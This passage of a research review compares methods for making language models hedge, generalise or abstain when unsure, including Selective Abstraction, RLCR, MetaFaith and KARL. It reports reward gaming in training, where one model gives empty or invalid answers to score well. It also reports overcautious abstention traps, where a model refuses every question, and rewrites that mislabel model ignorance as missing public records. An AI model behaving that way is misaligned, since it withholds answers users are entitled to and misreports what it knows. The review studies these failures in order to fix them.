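2. It splits the reply into single claims. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" becomes separate claims about her nationality, profession and date of birth.
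3. It gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of ever vaguer versions. For Marie Curie, "born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe". The series ends when a vaguer version would be trivial.
5. It scores the vaguer versions too, and the system keeps the most specific one above the threshold. If none passes, the system drops the claim.
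6. The model writes a new text from the remaining claims.

Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps in these series by hand. In 96% of them, the new version was less specific and followed from the one before.

When the model scores the vaguer versions of a claim, its prompt includes its confidence in the original and an instruction to score more general claims higher. This keeps the scores in a sensible order, but some of the increase may come from the instruction rather than the model's knowledge. A claim that is false at every level of detail can therefore still pass once it is vague enough.

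Stated percentages worked better than the alternatives when gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was tested on biographies, though they did poorly in several earlier studies. They ranked a right claim above a wrong one 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the best score based on word probabilities and 35% for P(True), which is worse than guessing. The test covered only one model and one set of questions.

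A biography of the film director George Cukor by the smaller gpt-oss-20b shows how the threshold changes a text.

| Threshold | Cukor's birth | Claims without support | Information retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 August 1899 | 70% | 100% |
| 75 | the 1890s | 38% | 68% |
| 98 | the 1890s | 17% | 18% |

Cukor was born on 7 July 1899, so the editing replaced a false date with the correct decade, although "1899" would also have been correct. At a threshold of 98, the text contains little of interest and ends with the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

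### How much information a claim contains

To measure how much a text loses, Goren and colleagues calculate how far each claim narrows down the people or things it could describe:

I = 1 − log(n) / log(N)

N is the number of things of the same kind, and n is the number of those that the claim fits. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores about 0.39 and "born in England" about 0.28. Scores range from 0 for a claim that fits everyone to 1 for a claim that fits only one person.

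The formula comes from entropy, because log(n) is the entropy of a choice among n equally likely possibilities. Like Ellinger and Groh's score for dates and places, it uses a log scale, but it counts the people who fit a claim instead of the possible answers to a question. This means it can also score claims that have no natural levels of detail, such as "has received two Emmy Awards".

The information in a text is the sum of the scores of its distinct claims. Retained information is the edited text's total divided by the original's. False claims count as much as true ones, so some of the information lost from Cukor's biography was false. Overlapping claims also count separately, so "has received several accolades" adds to the total even if the text later names the awards.

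Wikidata's counts are only a rough guide to the real numbers. For 500 claims, Goren and colleagues compared the scores based on Wikidata with those from an AI agent that estimated the counts by searching the web. The correlation was 0.75, and about half the scores differed by less than 0.05. The average difference was 0.135, more than the gap between "born in London" and "born in England". Averages over thousands of claims should be more reliable than the score of any single claim.

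Even exact counts would measure rarity rather than usefulness. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, "born on 4 August", with no year, scores about 0.36. That is higher than the score for "born in England", although most readers of a biography would probably rather know the country.

### The area under the risk curve

Goren and colleagues define risk as the share of a text's claims that a checking program finds no support for in Wikipedia, so it includes some true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention. In a manual check of 500 claims, about 92% of the claims the program accepted were correct, and it accepted about 90% of the correct claims.

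Raising the threshold usually lowers both the risk and the retained information. The risk curve plots one against the other for every threshold, and the area under it summarises the result:

AURC = ∫ R(φ) dφ

Here R(φ) is the risk when the text keeps a share φ of its information. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. For Cukor's biography, joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.31 between 18% and 100% of the information.

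Two methods may not reach the same range of retained information, so Goren and colleagues compare them only where their ranges overlap. Areas from different comparisons are therefore not comparable, but the percentage differences are easier to interpret.

### Results for five models

Goren and colleagues tested Selective Abstraction on 183 biography requests from the FactScore collection and 76 questions on 38 subjects from LongFact. They compared it with two simpler ways to treat claims below the threshold. Deletion removes the claims, while self-revision has the model rewrite each one freely, without a series of versions to choose from. The table shows how much smaller the area under the risk curve was with Selective Abstraction.

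| Model | Against deletion, FactScore | Against deletion, LongFact | Against self-revision, FactScore | Against self-revision, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 10.7% | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | 20.4% | −0.4% | 7.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 14.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.2% | 11.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Average | 20.7% | 13.2% | 7.1% | 8.3% |

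Selective Abstraction beat deletion in all ten comparisons. GPT-5.2 had the largest percentage reduction in area, but its area fell only from 0.116 to 0.075 because its biographies had few errors to begin with. The area for gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.604 to 0.446, a much larger reduction in errors.

The advantage over self-revision is smaller, and there was none for gpt-oss-120b on biographies. The reported improvement of 11.3% for gpt-oss-20b on biographies is also doubtful, because it falls outside the published 95% confidence interval of 16% to 23%. Much of the benefit seems to come from rewriting uncertain claims one at a time, and the ordered series adds a little more.

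With the same amount of information retained, revising the whole text at once had a higher risk than Selective Abstraction, by an average of 11 percentage points on biographies and 4 points on LongFact. A version of DRAG that merged five complete replies into one was 16 points worse on biographies and 26 points worse on LongFact. Goren and colleagues also put the threshold into the instructions for a single rewrite, but changing it from 10% to 90% made no consistent difference.

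### Choosing a threshold for a target error rate

A threshold of 98 left 17% of the claims in Cukor's biography without support, so a developer can't treat the threshold as an accuracy level. Goren and colleagues choose the threshold with a procedure based on split conformal prediction. For each claim in a set of sample replies, they check every version and record the lowest threshold at which the selected version is correct, which is 0 if the original claim is correct. They then sort these thresholds and take the one in position k, where k is calculated as for ranges but with the target error rate as α.

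Suppose 12 of 19 claims are correct as written, and the other seven become correct at thresholds of 55, 60, 70, 75, 85, 90 and 96. For a target error rate of 10%, k is 18, so the threshold is 90.

The average risk was close to the target over 100 trials for each model and question set, though single trials varied. Each trial used 30% of the prompts for calibration. Thresholds chosen on LongFact worked less well for biographies but still kept the risk broadly in line with the targets.

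The mathematical guarantee assumes that claims are exchangeable, but errors in a biography often come in groups, for instance when a model confuses two people with the same name. The guarantee also covers the selected claims rather than the final text, so it does not account for mistakes made in the last rewrite.

### Added cost and readers' preferences

In a test on ten biographies, editing took longer than writing. With gpt-oss-120b, writing a biography took 109 seconds, and writing and editing it took 281 seconds. With gpt-oss-20b, the times were 8.5 and 80 seconds. These times depend on processing many claims in parallel, so the amount of computation probably increases by a larger factor than the time.

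Extra reasoning that took a similar amount of time reduced risk less than Selective Abstraction did. For the larger model, extra reasoning reduced risk from 80.9% to 79.3%, while Selective Abstraction with a threshold of 80 reduced it to 64.2% and retained 76% of the information. For the smaller model, extra reasoning reduced risk from 91.8% to 80.1% and Selective Abstraction reduced it to 63.9%, but the edited text retained only 36% of the information.

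To see whether the edited replies were still useful, Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 pairs of edited and unedited replies from the point of view of the person asking. They did not tell it which reply was edited, and it judged each pair three times. The majority verdict favoured the edited reply in 58 pairs and the unedited one in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority verdict on 25.

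For GPT-5.2, however, the unedited reply was preferred 12 times and the edited one 3 times, with 5 ties. Its original replies were often just as accurate as the edited ones and contained more detail. This is only 20 pairs, but it suggests that heavy editing does more harm than good for models that make few errors. The preference study also doesn't test whether people make better decisions with the edited texts.

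### Vaguer claims as larger sets of answers

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, treat a claim as the set of possibilities in which it is true. "Born in 1958" allows 365 birthdays, while "I don't know" allows every possible date. Making a claim vaguer enlarges the set, and a model's repeated answers can show how large it needs to be. Their method has four steps:

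1. A small model, Llama 3 8B, answers a question 100 times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning.
2. The most common answer forms the starting set. A language model adds the most similar groups until the set contains a chosen share of the 100 answers.
3. GPT-4o writes a claim that fits the answers in the set but not the others.
4. Questions with known answers determine how large the share must be to keep the error rate below a target.

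Similarity matters more than frequency in the second step. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together. Unlike DRAG, this method lets the developer leave some samples out.

For example, Llama's most common answer for the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman was Kiev, which is wrong. A larger set of answers produced "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which is also wrong. A still larger set produced the same claim without "central or eastern", which made it true.

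Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy on SimpleQA and on real Google searches rose steadily as the sets grew and stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA, Llama became more accurate than the much stronger GPT-4o, but the comparison isn't fair because the grader accepted any true generalisation. For example, its instructions list "Something" as a consistent answer when the correct one is "Lion".

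A separate measure confirmed that the method made claims less informative as it made them more accurate, but the loss was gradual. When the researchers instead told Llama to make its answers vaguer, it tended to go straight to words such as "someone" or "something".

Because sampling 100 answers for every claim in a biography would be slow, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama on 3,770 examples from the two question sets to rewrite a claim in one step, at a requested level of confidence. The rewriting made claims from biographies more accurate, although the training data included no biographies. For example, one false claim placed the Indian town of Kadegaon in Kolhapur district. At the "confident" level, the trained model wrote only that the town was in a district of Maharashtra, which is true.

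Other rewrites were useless or misleading. The model changed the number of one-day internationals that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played to "a positive integer". It changed a birth date for Miguel Díaz first to "1994" and then to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". For the actor Tim Whitnall, it replaced a date with the claim that no information about his birth date was available, which presents the model's own ignorance as a gap in the public record.

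### Checking each claim against evidence

Huang and colleagues use a simpler method, with only one coarser version of each claim. Their system scores the original and the coarser version against evidence such as retrieved documents, so it does not depend only on the model's memory. It keeps the original if its score passes one threshold, uses the coarser version if that version's score passes another, and otherwise omits the claim.

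The score used to compare policies gives 1 point for a supported claim in full detail, 0.6 for a supported coarser claim and 0 for an omitted one, and deducts 1 point for an unsupported claim. The table shows the average score per claim for GPT-5.4's replies to the LongFact questions.

| Policy | Claims kept | Share supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Withhold whole replies | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
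| Delete single claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Coarser version or deletion, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Coarser version or deletion, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

Withholding whole replies scored worse than leaving them unedited. Making some claims less specific raised the score only slightly above that of deletion alone. Judging from the published figures, the calibrated system made about 260 claims less specific, or 2% of the total, and about 15 of these were still unsupported. The small advantage would remain even if a supported, less specific claim earned only 0.1 points instead of 0.6.

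The fixed thresholds were too cautious. They made about 2,100 claims less specific, most of them unnecessarily, and the lost detail cancelled most of the benefit of fewer errors. Huang and colleagues chose the calibrated thresholds on separate data to give the best score while limiting unsupported claims. They caution that this method does not provide a full conformal guarantee. They also warn that developers could use vagueness to make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommend reporting how much supported detail remains as well as how many claims have support.

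### Errors that editing misses or adds

Selective Abstraction leaves a false claim unchanged if the model is confident enough in it. Qwen3-4B wrote in a biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey that he was the 14th player chosen in the 2009 draft, but he was the seventh. The claim remained unchanged at a confidence threshold of 99, although the editing had removed nearly three quarters of the biography's information.

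The final rewrite can also change claims. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare about 24,400 selected claims with the rebuilt texts. About 96% were fully present, 2% had lost some detail, 2% were missing and 0.2% were distorted. Some omissions were deliberate, because the rewriting model is instructed to leave out vague statements.

This check covered lost or altered claims but not new ones. In gpt-oss-120b's original reply about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, people caught the virus from animal blood or tissue. The most heavily edited version mentions only "infected bodily fluids" and adds the claim that the virus spreads by direct contact between people.

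Rewriting can also make a text sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from research findings and X-ray reports. Depending on the model and the type of sentence, 24% to 64% of the paraphrases changed how certain the sentence sounded. Across all the rewriting tasks in the study, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Selective Abstraction should be less vulnerable to this because it conveys doubt by leaving out detail, but a "possibly" in one of its claims could still disappear.

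Editing claims separately can remove context that another claim needs. In ten biographies, Goren and colleagues found 114 cases in which one claim depended on another for its meaning, but editing left only four of the dependent claims unclear. Arguments are harder to edit this way. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) explains that judging claims independently is adequate for biographies but fails for reasoning, where each statement needs support from earlier ones. If an editor makes a premise vaguer, the conclusion may no longer follow, even if both statements are true.

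Some newer methods assess claims before the model writes its final text, so the text doesn't have to be rebuilt afterward. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to reason in single claims, state its confidence in each, and use that confidence to decide what to include. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) rates the reliability of each reasoning step and uses only reliable content in the answer. Both methods still depend on the model's own confidence.

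## Stating a guess together with its uncertainty

Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879. A model with high confidence in the month and year but not the day could answer "March 1879", or it could include its best guess for the day and answer "probably 10 March 1879". The second answer has the wrong day, but "probably" marks it as uncertain, and on another question the guess might be right.

A single hedge on a whole date doesn't show which part is uncertain. Answering "March 1879" leaves out only the uncertain day, but it also loses the guess. Hedging each part separately, as in "March 1879, possibly the 10th", keeps the guess and shows which part is uncertain.

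### Scoring the match between words and confidence

A hedge is faithful if the doubt it expresses matches how often the model would contradict itself when asked again. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) score this by comparing two numbers for each claim in a reply. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim being true, judging only from the wording. Confidence is the share of 20 more sampled answers that do not contradict the claim. A second language model estimates decisiveness and checks for contradictions.

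Faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

In the invented example, three of the ten sampled birth dates for Mark Bils were 22 March 1958, and seven of the ten were in 1958. The table shows scores for some possible replies, assuming readers take "probably" to mean 70% and "perhaps" to mean 40%.

| Reply | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "22 March 1958" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
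| "Probably 22 March 1958" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| "1958" | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| "Probably 1958" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| "Probably 1958, perhaps 22 March" | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.95 |

The score gives no credit for detail. "The twentieth century", stated flatly, would also get 1.00, because none of the ten dates contradicts it.

Counting contradictions can also make a model look too sure of a detail. If it answered "22 March 1958" once and "1958" every other time, no other answer would contradict the day, so its measured confidence in the day would be 1.

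Faithfulness is different from correctness. A model that always gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, without hedging, is perfectly faithful but wrong. Yona and colleagues call this kind of error an honest mistake in their 2026 paper, and they expect only better knowledge to remove it. A model that always correctly answers Honolulu would still be unfaithful if it added "possibly".

### What counts as a good score

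A simple average over questions would give a high score to a model that is usually confident, even if it never hedged, because its wording would usually come close to matching its confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the bands. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its confidence averages about 0.5 when every band counts equally.

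The paper uses 0.5 as its baseline for cMFG, but a model can score 0.75 by attaching the same hedge to every answer, if readers take that hedge to mean 50%. The gap between decisiveness and confidence then averages 0.25. A cMFG between 0.5 and 0.75 is therefore not enough to show that the hedges follow the model's confidence.

The five models in the 2024 test, from the GPT and Gemini families, scored 0.52 to 0.57 without special instructions because they almost never hedged. An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects. Adding worked examples to the instruction lowered that score to 0.53. GPT-4 reached at most 0.63. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge some answers they kept changing. An instruction to give less specific answers when unsure left every score between 0.51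 and 0.54.

### Keeping answers that abstention would discard

Yona and colleagues argue for hedging because a model cannot separate all its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 60% confidence, so about 60 are right. To avoid the 40 or so errors by abstaining, it would have to withhold all 100 answers. If it hedges them suitably instead, the reader gets the right answers, and the wrong ones are presented as guesses rather than facts. They compare this with a doctor whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

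They also consider faithful uncertainty easier to achieve than factual accuracy, because it depends only on the model's confidence, which is contained in its own parameters.

The argument is convincing for answers with middling confidence, although the reader still has to find out which 40 are wrong. It is much weaker for a detail that the model doesn't know at all. If each guess at a day has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, 1,000 hedged guesses will include about three right days and about 997 wrong ones. In that case, it is more useful to give only the year, or to give the year and say that the day is unknown.

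One objection is that users prefer decisive answers and that constant hedging looks incompetent. Yona and colleagues reply that they are concerned with factual questions rather than creative work, and that a model can hedge just one date or one line of code. They agree that if a model hedges everything equally, the reader can't tell which claims are uncertain.

They also warn that a model could learn to sound uncertain without sensing its own state. For example, it might hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. This would often work, since models know less about obscure people, but it would fail for an obscure person the model knows well. They point to three ways to detect such shortcuts: experiments that plant a concept in a model's internal activity, tests of whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does, and games that a model can win only by judging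 its own confidence.

### RLCR: rewarding an honest percentage

A developer can train a model to state its confidence as a percentage and check that percentage against the truth. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of response that earn a high reward. Their method, RLCR, subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer:

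R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by giving an honest percentage, as it does under the Brier score alone. The reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer that is easier to judge.

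Both parts of the reward matter. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one can cause the same failure. An answer with a 25% chance of being right, stated with 25% confidence, then gets an average reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence gets 0. Trained with this reward in a small prediction game, the model gave an invalid answer nearly every time. This did not happen in a more realistic test on questions with supporting passages.

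The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies passages with each question. The researchers removed some of the needed passages so that the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. RLCR gave an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.03.

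Two of the other tests asked for facts from memory, without passages.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | None | 57.8% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| TriviaQA | Right answers only | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| TriviaQA | RLCR | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| SimpleQA | None | 13.5% | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| SimpleQA | Right answers only | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
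| SimpleQA | RLCR | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

RLCR made the model's stated percentages useful on TriviaQA, but on the obscure facts in SimpleQA they were still poor, though far better than before. A model that stated 12% for every SimpleQA answer would have had a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.11, less than half of RLCR's 0.24.

One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. After ordinary training, the model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. After RLCR, it named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, noting that he was not a well-known oceanographer. Both answers are wrong, but a reader can tell from the stated confidence that the second is a guess.

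RLCR has the model write an analysis of its doubts before it states a percentage. Leaving out the analysis raised the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, while adding one to the model trained without RLCR lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit comes from RLCR's reward. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the RLCR model's confidence in rival answers still often added up to more than 100%.

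The reward doesn't specify how much detail an answer should have. If the grader requires a full date, a model that knows only the year can earn almost nothing. If the grader accepts any true answer, the expected reward, p², is highest for the vaguest one. To make good use of partial knowledge, a developer would have to combine the Brier penalty with credit for detail.

### MetaFaith: changing only the instructions

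The remaining methods aim for faithfulness rather than truth. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) first tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without instructions to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Even with the best of four simple instructions for each set, the average reached only 0.50 to 0.62.

Their own method needs no training. A strong model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. The most successful version describes the answering model as highly aware of its uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. The table shows the results on PopQA, averaged over 20 such prompts for each method.

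| Model | Simple instruction | Examples of hedges only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Liu and colleagues call the description of self-awareness crucial, but examples of hedges account for at least half of the gain for every model. No score exceeds the 0.75 that a model could get by using the same hedge in every answer, so the improvement might come largely from hedging more often. Measuring how closely decisiveness follows confidence from one answer to the next would show whether it does.

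People preferred the MetaFaith replies to those produced with the simple instruction 83% of the time. Both came from models told to express uncertainty, so this isn't evidence against the objection that users prefer decisive answers.

The study also tested whether methods designed to match confidence to accuracy improve faithfulness. One of them, which prompts a model to list facts and reflect on them, lowered GPT-4o mini's cMFG on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. This supports the view that matching confidence to accuracy and being faithful are different goals, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret because cMFG can fall below 0.25 only if some confidence bands contain no answers.

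### Fine-tuning on a model's own hedged answers

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) train a model to hedge its answers, without needing to know the correct ones. They sample ten answers to each question and, for each answer, measure the share of the other nine that are consistent with it. A fixed table converts this share into a hedge, from "impossible" at 10% or less, through "unlikely" at 20 to 30% and "likely" at 55 to 70%, to "certain" above 90%. A second model adds the hedge to the answer. They then train the first model on the hedged answers.

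The experiments used 5,654 PopQA questions and three open models. For OLMo2 13B, cMFG on PopQA rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while an instruction to hedge gave 0.58. On two other question sets, cMFG reached 0.76 and 0.77. The content of the answers changed little, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. A different list of hedges worked about as well, with a cMFG of 0.80.

These scores are only slightly above 0.75, but the trained model didn't use the same hedge for every answer. About 54% of its PopQA answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", and the rest were spread over the other seven levels.

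Those two phrases can make a guess read as a denial. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model sometimes answered that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell did. A reader would take this as evidence against Michell, but the model had only produced his name once among many others. If a rarely sampled answer is correct, the reply becomes a confident denial of the truth. The accuracy figures don't reflect this problem because the grader checked only whether the right name appeared somewhere in the reply. "I don't know, but one guess is Roger Michell" would express the same low confidence without implying that he didn't direct the film.

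The method also handles partial knowledge badly. In the Bils example, "22 March 1958" agrees with two of the other nine samples, so the method would label this date "unlikely" in the training sentence. It would label a date that came up only once "impossible". Neither label shows that the model is fairly sure of the year. Applying the same procedure separately to the year and the day would fix this, but Eikema and colleagues treated each short answer as a single claim.

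Training data of this kind can also go out of date, because the right hedge depends on what the model knows. Yona and colleagues point out that this knowledge changes during training while the examples stay fixed. A model could then learn to express doubt about something it now knows, or confidence about something it doesn't.

### Rewarding a model for judging its own hedges

Reinforcement learning can re-measure a model's confidence as the model changes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) have a model write a confidence score after each sentence. The reward depends mainly on how well these scores match the agreement among sampled answers, and less on accuracy, calibration and format.

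The "metacognitive feedback" is an extra step. The model also predicts what share of its confidence scores are close to the measured values, and the system compares this prediction with the true share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − true share)²

If a response is more faithful than the average for its question, the system multiplies the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 + Z. If 80% of a response's scores are close and the model predicted 50%, Z is 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no boost, so a model can't benefit from correctly predicting that its scores are bad.

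The researchers trained the model on 2,000 PopQA questions. To choose them, they had the model rate how well its hedges matched its confidence and took the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. After training, another model can replace the numbers with suitable verbal hedges, so a developer can change the wording for a different audience without retraining.

The next table gives average results over ten question sets, including some on mathematics and science. Its faithfulness score is a revised cMFG, designed to be fairer to models whose confidence covers only a limited range.

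| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without feedback | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With feedback, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
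| With feedback, words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

With MetaFaith prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. After training, both small models were more faithful than these much larger models, though less accurate. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The reported gain of "up to 63%" from feedback is Qwen's increase from 0.51 to 0.83. Llama gained only 9%. On PopQA itself, Qwen scored 0.75 without feedback and 0.85 with it, so most of its gain came from question sets it had not trained on. Feedback made Llama more faithful but also made its confidence less informative about the truth, as the Brier score between its sampling agreement and its accuracy was 0.26 with feedback and 0.20 without.

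The results make simple imitation less likely. Learning to doubt rare names would help a model little with mathematics problems, yet both models scored at least 0.83 on them. Training on mathematics or other tasks instead of PopQA gave similar averages, between 0.80 and 0.81. But these tests compare outputs, and the models could still be basing their hedges on other features of a question, such as its difficulty. Liu and colleagues caution that better self-assessment on this task is not the same as general self-awareness.

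## Training models to abstain

A guess that is almost certainly wrong is of little use even with a hedge, so developers also train models to abstain. Most of their methods classify replies only as right, wrong or "I don't know". A model that can correctly give the year of someone's birth but not the day can therefore learn to withhold the year as well.

### Labels fixed before training

Early methods used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once and compared its answers with the reference answers. Each example reply gave the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaced the answer.

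"R-Tuning: Instructing Large Language Models to Say 'I Don't Know'" tested whether the trained models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. On factual questions from unfamiliar subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 77 out of 100 after R-Tuning and 64 after ordinary training. The smaller LLaMA-7B scored slightly lower after R-Tuning (75) than after ordinary training (78).

If a model gives Mark Bils's date of birth as "22 March 1958", R-Tuning counts the answer as wrong. The main version then trains the model on the correct date, "1 December 1958", followed by "I am unsure", which casts doubt on a year that the model had right. The variant removes the whole date, including the year.

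Like fixed examples of hedged answers, these labels go out of date as the model learns. The main version shows the model the right answers to questions it got wrong, but keeps "I am unsure" attached to them. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KARL* that a developer also needs new labels for every model.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the "I don't know" variant on general-knowledge questions, then gave it multiple-choice science questions. The original model had answered 82% of these correctly, but the trained model abstained on 88% and answered only 10% correctly. Stale labels alone can't explain such a large drop, so the model probably learned to abstain far too broadly.

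### Three rewards and a group of eight replies

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by grading the model's new replies throughout training. TruthRL, a 2025 method, uses a common scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, as under AA-Omniscience's index, a model scores best on average if it answers only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

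In practice, training can miss this target badly. A popular algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's reward r with the others:

Advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages in three groups of eight replies.

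| Replies in the group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 2 abstentions, 4 wrong | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 abstentions | – | 0 | – |

In the group with no right answers, the average reward is −0.75, so an abstention has a positive advantage even though its reward is 0. Lowering that reward doesn't help. At −0.9, the advantage would still be +1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the abstention's reward and the average.

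Gao and colleagues sampled groups of eight replies per question from two small models. Among the groups that could affect how often a model abstains, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. Early in training, these groups push the model towards abstaining before it has had much chance to find right answers. In one setting, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on every question. Every group then contained only abstentions, as in the last row of the table, and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

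The calculation leaves out what the wrong answers have in common. If the question asks for Bils's date of birth, all six wrong answers may give the year 1958. The model still learns to say "I don't know" as strongly as if it had given six different years.

### How KARL avoids the trap

KARL bases the rewards on whether any of the eight answers in a group is right. If at least one is, a right answer earns 1 and everything else, including abstaining, earns −1. If none is, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. KARL repeats this check during training, so its estimate of what the model knows stays current.

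These rewards alone would still favour abstention early on, so KARL has two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a right answer have no effect on the model. In the second stage, all questions use the new rewards, which turn many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google searches.

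| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| R-Tuning variant | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6.4 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Three fixed rewards | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

KARL gave 7.8 more right answers per 100 questions than the three fixed rewards, but also 5.2 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a right one. The trade-off was much better on biomedical questions, with 18.7 more right answers and 5.5 more wrong ones. But when Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, KARL added more wrong answers (19.1) than right ones (14.4) on NaturalQuestions. KARL still does better there on their combined score, because that score penalizes heavy abstention.

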